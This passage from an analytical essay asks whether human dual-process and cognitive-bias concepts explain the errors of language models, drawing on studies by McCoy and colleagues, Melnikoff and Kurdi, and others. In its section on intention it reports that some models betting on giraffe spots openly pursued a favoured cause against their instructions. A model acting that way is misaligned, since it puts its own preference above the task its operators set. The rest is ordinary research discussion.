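A newer result challenges the link between automatic processing and error. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) distinguish two ways of judging an option in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*. A person can rely only on how rewarding the option has been, or use what they know about causes to work out where it will lead. Suppose a driver always takes the first exit for cheap petrol, then hears that the station at the second exit has cut its prices. On the standard view, the driver's deliberate judgement switches at once, while the gut preference for the first exit remains.

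To test this, Melnikoff and Kurdi had 989 people play a game about feeding a piglet. Players fuelled a machine with either pinecones or seeds. One fuel made it dispense whatever the piglet needed to grow (food for some players, water for others), and the other made it dispense something that shrank the piglet. After 20 rounds, some players watched ten demonstrations that food and water now had the opposite effects. Neither fuel appeared in the demonstrations, so these players had to infer that the better fuel had changed too.

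A gut preference based only on past rewards should have stayed the same. But on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), these players' preference for the old fuel was 0.21, compared with 0.38 among players for whom nothing had changed. In another experiment with a different indirect measure, it was 0.03 compared with 0.21. Melnikoff and Kurdi conclude that automatic evaluation may have surprisingly little to do with bad decisions. Past rewards may still have counted for something, since the IAT preference shrank rather than reversed, but the players' deliberate preferences didn't reverse either.

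They also point to an experiment that poses a problem for Evans and Stanovich's definition. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they slow down when the word names a different colour, because they read it automatically. Giving people something to hold in working memory can eliminate this slowdown. If reading is autonomous and needs hardly any working memory, it's hard to see why a memory load should stop it.

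This dispute could both strengthen and weaken the comparison with models. If people's automatic evaluations can chain causes together, they look more like Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-step inference from Dallas to Austin. But if automatic processing isn't especially prone to error, calling a model's bias automatic explains less about it.

### Which human effects are real?

Researchers have failed to replicate prominent results on social priming, which were some of the best-known evidence for automatic influences on behaviour. In social priming, a passing cue is supposed to change a person's behaviour without their noticing. For example, in a famous experiment by Bargh, people who had solved word puzzles about old age then walked out of the laboratory more slowly.

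The pseudonymous blogger Literal Banana argues in "Against Automaticity" that priming, nudges and most cognitive biases aren't real. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in "Here's Why Automaticity Is Real Actually". He agrees that the walking result is false but argues that the core findings on cognitive biases have held up in replications, including the mistake people make about Linda the bank teller and the greater weight they give to losses than to gains. He also cites a study of 13 million New York taxi rides, in which the card machine suggested different tips on shorter and longer rides and the average tip changed with the suggestions.

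Alexander compares cognitive biases to optical illusions. A good illusion is powerful and easy to reproduce, but such illusions are rare in ordinary life, and people who see one often learn to allow for it, as desert nomads do with mirages. On this view, a bias can be real in the laboratory without determining most of what people do.

So it matters which human effect a researcher compares a model with. Anchoring and default effects are well replicated in people, but a claim that one stray word in a prompt works on a model "as priming works on people" may have no reliable human effect behind it. Even a well-replicated effect may not be automatic. For example, a passenger who taps the middle tip button might have decided that the middle amount is fair.

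### What would the four features mean in a model?

Even if psychologists agreed about people, their tests would need translating. The table sets out the closest available measure for each feature of automaticity.

| Feature | Test in people | Nearest measure in a model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Ask people what influenced them and check their answers against an experiment | How often the reasoning cites the factor, answers to direct questions, and the contents of the J-space | A reliable way to tell a real report from a plausible guess |
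| Intention | See whether the effect occurs when it serves none of the person's goals | See whether the effect occurs when it goes against the instructions | A way to establish the model's goals separately from its prompt and its behaviour |
| Efficiency | Add a second task or a time limit | Count or cap the reasoning tokens, or have the model hold a concept in mind | Good evidence that the two tasks compete for one limited resource |
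| Control | Ask people to resist the effect, or pay them to | Tell the model to ignore the factor | A way to tell a failed attempt from no attempt |

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) includes a small test of GPT-4's awareness of what it finds difficult. The researchers took fifteen questions that GPT-4 had just got wrong, such as counting a list of 29 letters, and asked it to rate how hard each had been on a scale from 1 to 10. It rated them all 1, explaining in one case that counting is straightforward for a computer program. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was relying on a general idea of what computers find easy. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain themselves as an outsider would. Because the test deliberately used only questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, it doesn't measure how well GPT-4 judges difficulty overall.

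Intention is the hardest feature to apply to language models. A typist wants to write a letter before any experiment begins, but the bank's model gets its task from the bank. One solution is to treat the instructions as the goal, and to call the choir effect unintended because the bank asked only about credit risk. This fails if the model has preferences of its own. In the bets on giraffe spots, some models openly aimed for the number that would help the good cause, so that influence can hardly be called unintended, even though it went against the instructions.

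Efficiency has the most promising measure, the number of tokens a model uses. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, to make acronyms from the first letters of words, which is common in online text, or from the second letters, which is rare. Its accuracy was 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens for the rare one. The familiar task apparently took less work, as it does for a person with practice. The same happened with a simple cipher but not with the other three types of task. Even for the easy acronyms, o1 used a chain of thought, so the familiar task needed less deliberation but may still have needed some.

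Testing whether a model can control a bias is easier than interpreting the result. Lou and Sun found that telling GPT models to ignore an anchor didn't remove its effect. If a person showed the same result, we would take it as evidence that they had tried to ignore the anchor and failed. The model may instead have just answered a slightly longer prompt, without making a separate attempt to resist the anchor.

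### What is a model short of?

Psychologists explain shortcuts in human thinking by limits on time, attention and effort. A person who estimates from an anchor, for example, avoids the effort of working out an answer from scratch. If a language model has no similar limits, calling its error a "heuristic" labels the error without explaining it.

A model can't save effort by skipping layers, since every token passes through all of them. But it may run short of steps, because the number of layers limits how many it can take before producing a token. If that limit causes a bias, writing out the reasoning should reduce the bias, but Kraishan found no reliable decline in any of the six biases he tested.

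The shortage may instead occur during training. A limited set of weights must predict an enormous variety of text, so training may favour rough patterns that often work over exact rules that seldom apply. If so, a larger model might be less biased, while longer reasoning might do little to reduce bias. The evidence on model size is mixed. Knipper and colleagues found that larger models tended to show less bias in decisions, whereas Bai and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in larger models on their word lists.

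Limited effort doesn't fully explain human shortcuts either, since paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring. It is one hypothesis, and researchers who apply it to a model need to specify what the model is short of and test what happens when it has more.

### Errors that a human test would miss

McCoy and colleagues argue that evaluators who rely on tests designed to find human errors will notice what models share with people and overlook the weaknesses that only models have. They propose starting from the problem the model was trained to solve, much as a biologist might start from the problems an animal evolved to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than related jays that store less. A language model was trained to predict the next word of internet text, so it should do better with common tasks and likely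 sentences than with rare ones, even when the correct answer doesn't depend on likelihood.

One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence encoded with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

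A person working through the letters would have no obvious reason to find 12 harder than 13, and a slip would probably produce a misspelt word, not a fluent sentence about something else. Other results look just as odd. GPT-4 was better at counting to 100 than to many smaller but rarer numbers, such as 59. It multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, but 17% of the time when they were spelled out in alternating capitals.

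The likelihood of the answer mattered too. With one shift cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Bayes' rule shows how this could happen:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{message}) \propto P(\text{message} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

One of the test sentences ended with "a bridge of their owl", and models tended to decode the last word as "own". Suppose, with invented numbers, that decoding is slightly unreliable, so the coded letters fit "owl" with a weight of 0.9 and "own" with 0.1. Suppose also that "own" is 100 times as likely as "owl" to end such a sentence. "Owl" then scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and "own" scores 0.1 × 100 = 10, so "own" wins with a probability of about 92%. For a perfect decoder, "own" would have a weight of zero, and its likelihood wouldn't matter.

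McCoy and colleagues think people would also make the "own" mistake, since people often read an implausible sentence as the plausible one it resembles. They expect people to be much less affected by whether the shift is 12 or 13. This difference is a reasonable expectation, but they didn't test any people. GPT-4 is also an old model now. When they tested o1 a year later, it was much better at the rare tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

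With this approach, the bank could run checks that no list of human biases would include, such as whether a rating changes when the applicant's income is written in words instead of digits, or whether the model avoids ratings that people rarely give in online text. The approach also covers hidden social biases, because McCoy and colleagues count them among the effects of training on internet text.

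### Underrating a model

Judging models by human standards can also make them look less capable than they are. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call this anthropocentric bias and describe two forms of it. Evaluators may take a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, when something incidental to the test got in the way. Or they may deny that a successful method shows real competence because people don't use it.

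The experiments described earlier offer possible examples of both. The original GPT-3 tended to pick the last product, so its choices revealed little about how it evaluated prices. Claude 3.5 Haiku's unusual way of adding gives the right answer, so it would be a mistake to call it a mere shortcut just because the model's explanation describes another method.

Evaluators can still use human tests. Frederick's questions revealed a predictable error in GPT-3, and Kraishan's models anchored in the same direction as people. McCoy and colleagues recommend that researchers first describe a model's behaviour in terms of how it was made, and only then ask where that description fits people and where it doesn't. Researchers who begin by asking whether the model is like a person can take almost any mixed result as confirmation of what they already thought.

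They acknowledge that their account covers only next-word prediction and leaves post-training for later work. Someone who knew only that internet text contains many stereotypes against women and minorities would probably not have predicted that the hidden biases in Arcuschin and colleagues' tests would favour these groups.

### "It answered too fast, so let it think"

Calling a model's bias "System 1" suggests that the model answered too quickly and would do better if it took its time. Even for people, taking more time is poor general advice. According to Evans and Stanovich, quick responses usually serve people well in environments where practised cues are reliable, but not in others, such as a supermarket laid out to exploit shoppers' habits. Extra time also won't help people who see no reason to use it, and Evans and Stanovich cite evidence that people seldom reconsider an answer that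 feels right, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy.

In a model, the extra thinking comes from the same kind of process as the answer. McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways this could have kept o1 sensitive to likelihood. The wording of its reasoning may tend towards likely text, and it may favour lines of reasoning that lead to more plausible results.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on the cause of the error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) concerns tasks in which one slip ruins the result, such as tracking a program's state through a series of changes. Its framework predicts that extended reasoning helps up to some number of steps and makes results worse beyond it. For example, if a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair mistakes, it will complete 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). The prediction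 doesn't extend to approximate judgements, which probably include most credit ratings.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) separates losses in a game into those from sampling (roughly, gathering information) and those from inference (roughly, drawing conclusions). Reasoning mainly reduced the inference losses and left a gap in sampling. If the bank's model lacks an applicant's repayment record, longer reasoning about the rest of the file can't make up for that.

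The labels don't even lead consistently to the same remedy. A bank following the usual analogy would pay for more reasoning. Roitman instead treats language models as System 2 and recommends fast specialised models for bounded decisions such as flagging spam, so his version would lead the bank to consider a model that does no reasoning. He puts the specialised models' response times at 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a typical language model. He values them partly because their stated probabilities can be better matched to how often they are right.

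A plainer description of the problem suggests different remedies. If the model has learned that singers are good borrowers, the bank could delete hobbies from the file before the model reads it. That would work whether the hobby's influence was fast or slow, and whether or not the model could report it.

### When is the comparison worth keeping?

People who use the comparison can reply that a model and a person may do the same job in similar ways despite being built differently, and that they never meant to describe mechanisms. McCoy and colleagues accept that this can happen. They cite research on BERT, an early language model. It had to deal with the same linguistic structure as the language software that engineers had built by hand, and it ended up analysing sentences through much the same series of steps.

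This reply works only if we can identify a function that the bias serves in both people and models. We can for belief bias, because a tendency to accept believable statements helps people in everyday life and helps models predict words. The shared function of effort-saving shortcuts is much less clear, because nobody has shown what a model saves by using them.

The other common defence is that the comparison produces hypotheses, and it has. Lee and Lai would have had little reason to count reasoning tokens under matched and mismatched rules if psychologists hadn't timed people on the same kind of task. But a hypothesis can be worth testing and still turn out wrong, and this defence gives no reason to keep using the comparison once those hypotheses have been tested.

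A stricter rule would keep the comparison only where it predicts the result of an intervention better than a plain account of what the model has learned. On the plain account, training left the model with certain regularities, such as a link between choirs and reliability, and its answers follow them. Before an experiment, researchers would write down the direction and, if possible, the size of the change each account predicts. If the two did equally well, researchers would prefer the plain account because it assumes less about the model.

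Suppose a model's anchoring score is 0.16 without reasoning. The comparison predicts that it will fall to 0.08 with reasoning, and the plain account predicts no change. A result of 0.09 would favour the comparison, and a result of 0.15 would favour the plain account. One result would be weak evidence, so researchers would have to repeat the test with other models and questions.

The same rule applies to the plain account, that a model learned its bias in training. Once a bias has been found, it's easy to attribute it to the training text, or to post-training if it runs opposite to the stereotypes in that text. Used this way, the account would fit any result, so it hasn't predicted the one that was found.

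The grocery experiment slightly favours the comparison, because dual-process theory correctly predicted that reasoning would weaken the effect of a preselected option, and the plain account did not obviously imply this. However, GPT-3 stopped making its error about machines and widgets when it was shown two solved examples, which counts against the comparison because two examples would not have corrected a well-practised human habit.

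The time-pressure experiments on belief bias suggest a more demanding test. Researchers could have a model judge new arguments while remembering a list of unrelated words. If the model became less logical and *more* inclined to accept believable conclusions, as happens in people, the comparison would have predicted something that the plain account gives no particular reason to expect. If the model just made more errors of every kind, the list would only have made the task harder. Researchers could run the same experiment with loan applications to see whether the extra point for singing in a choir grows when the model has to keep track of something else.
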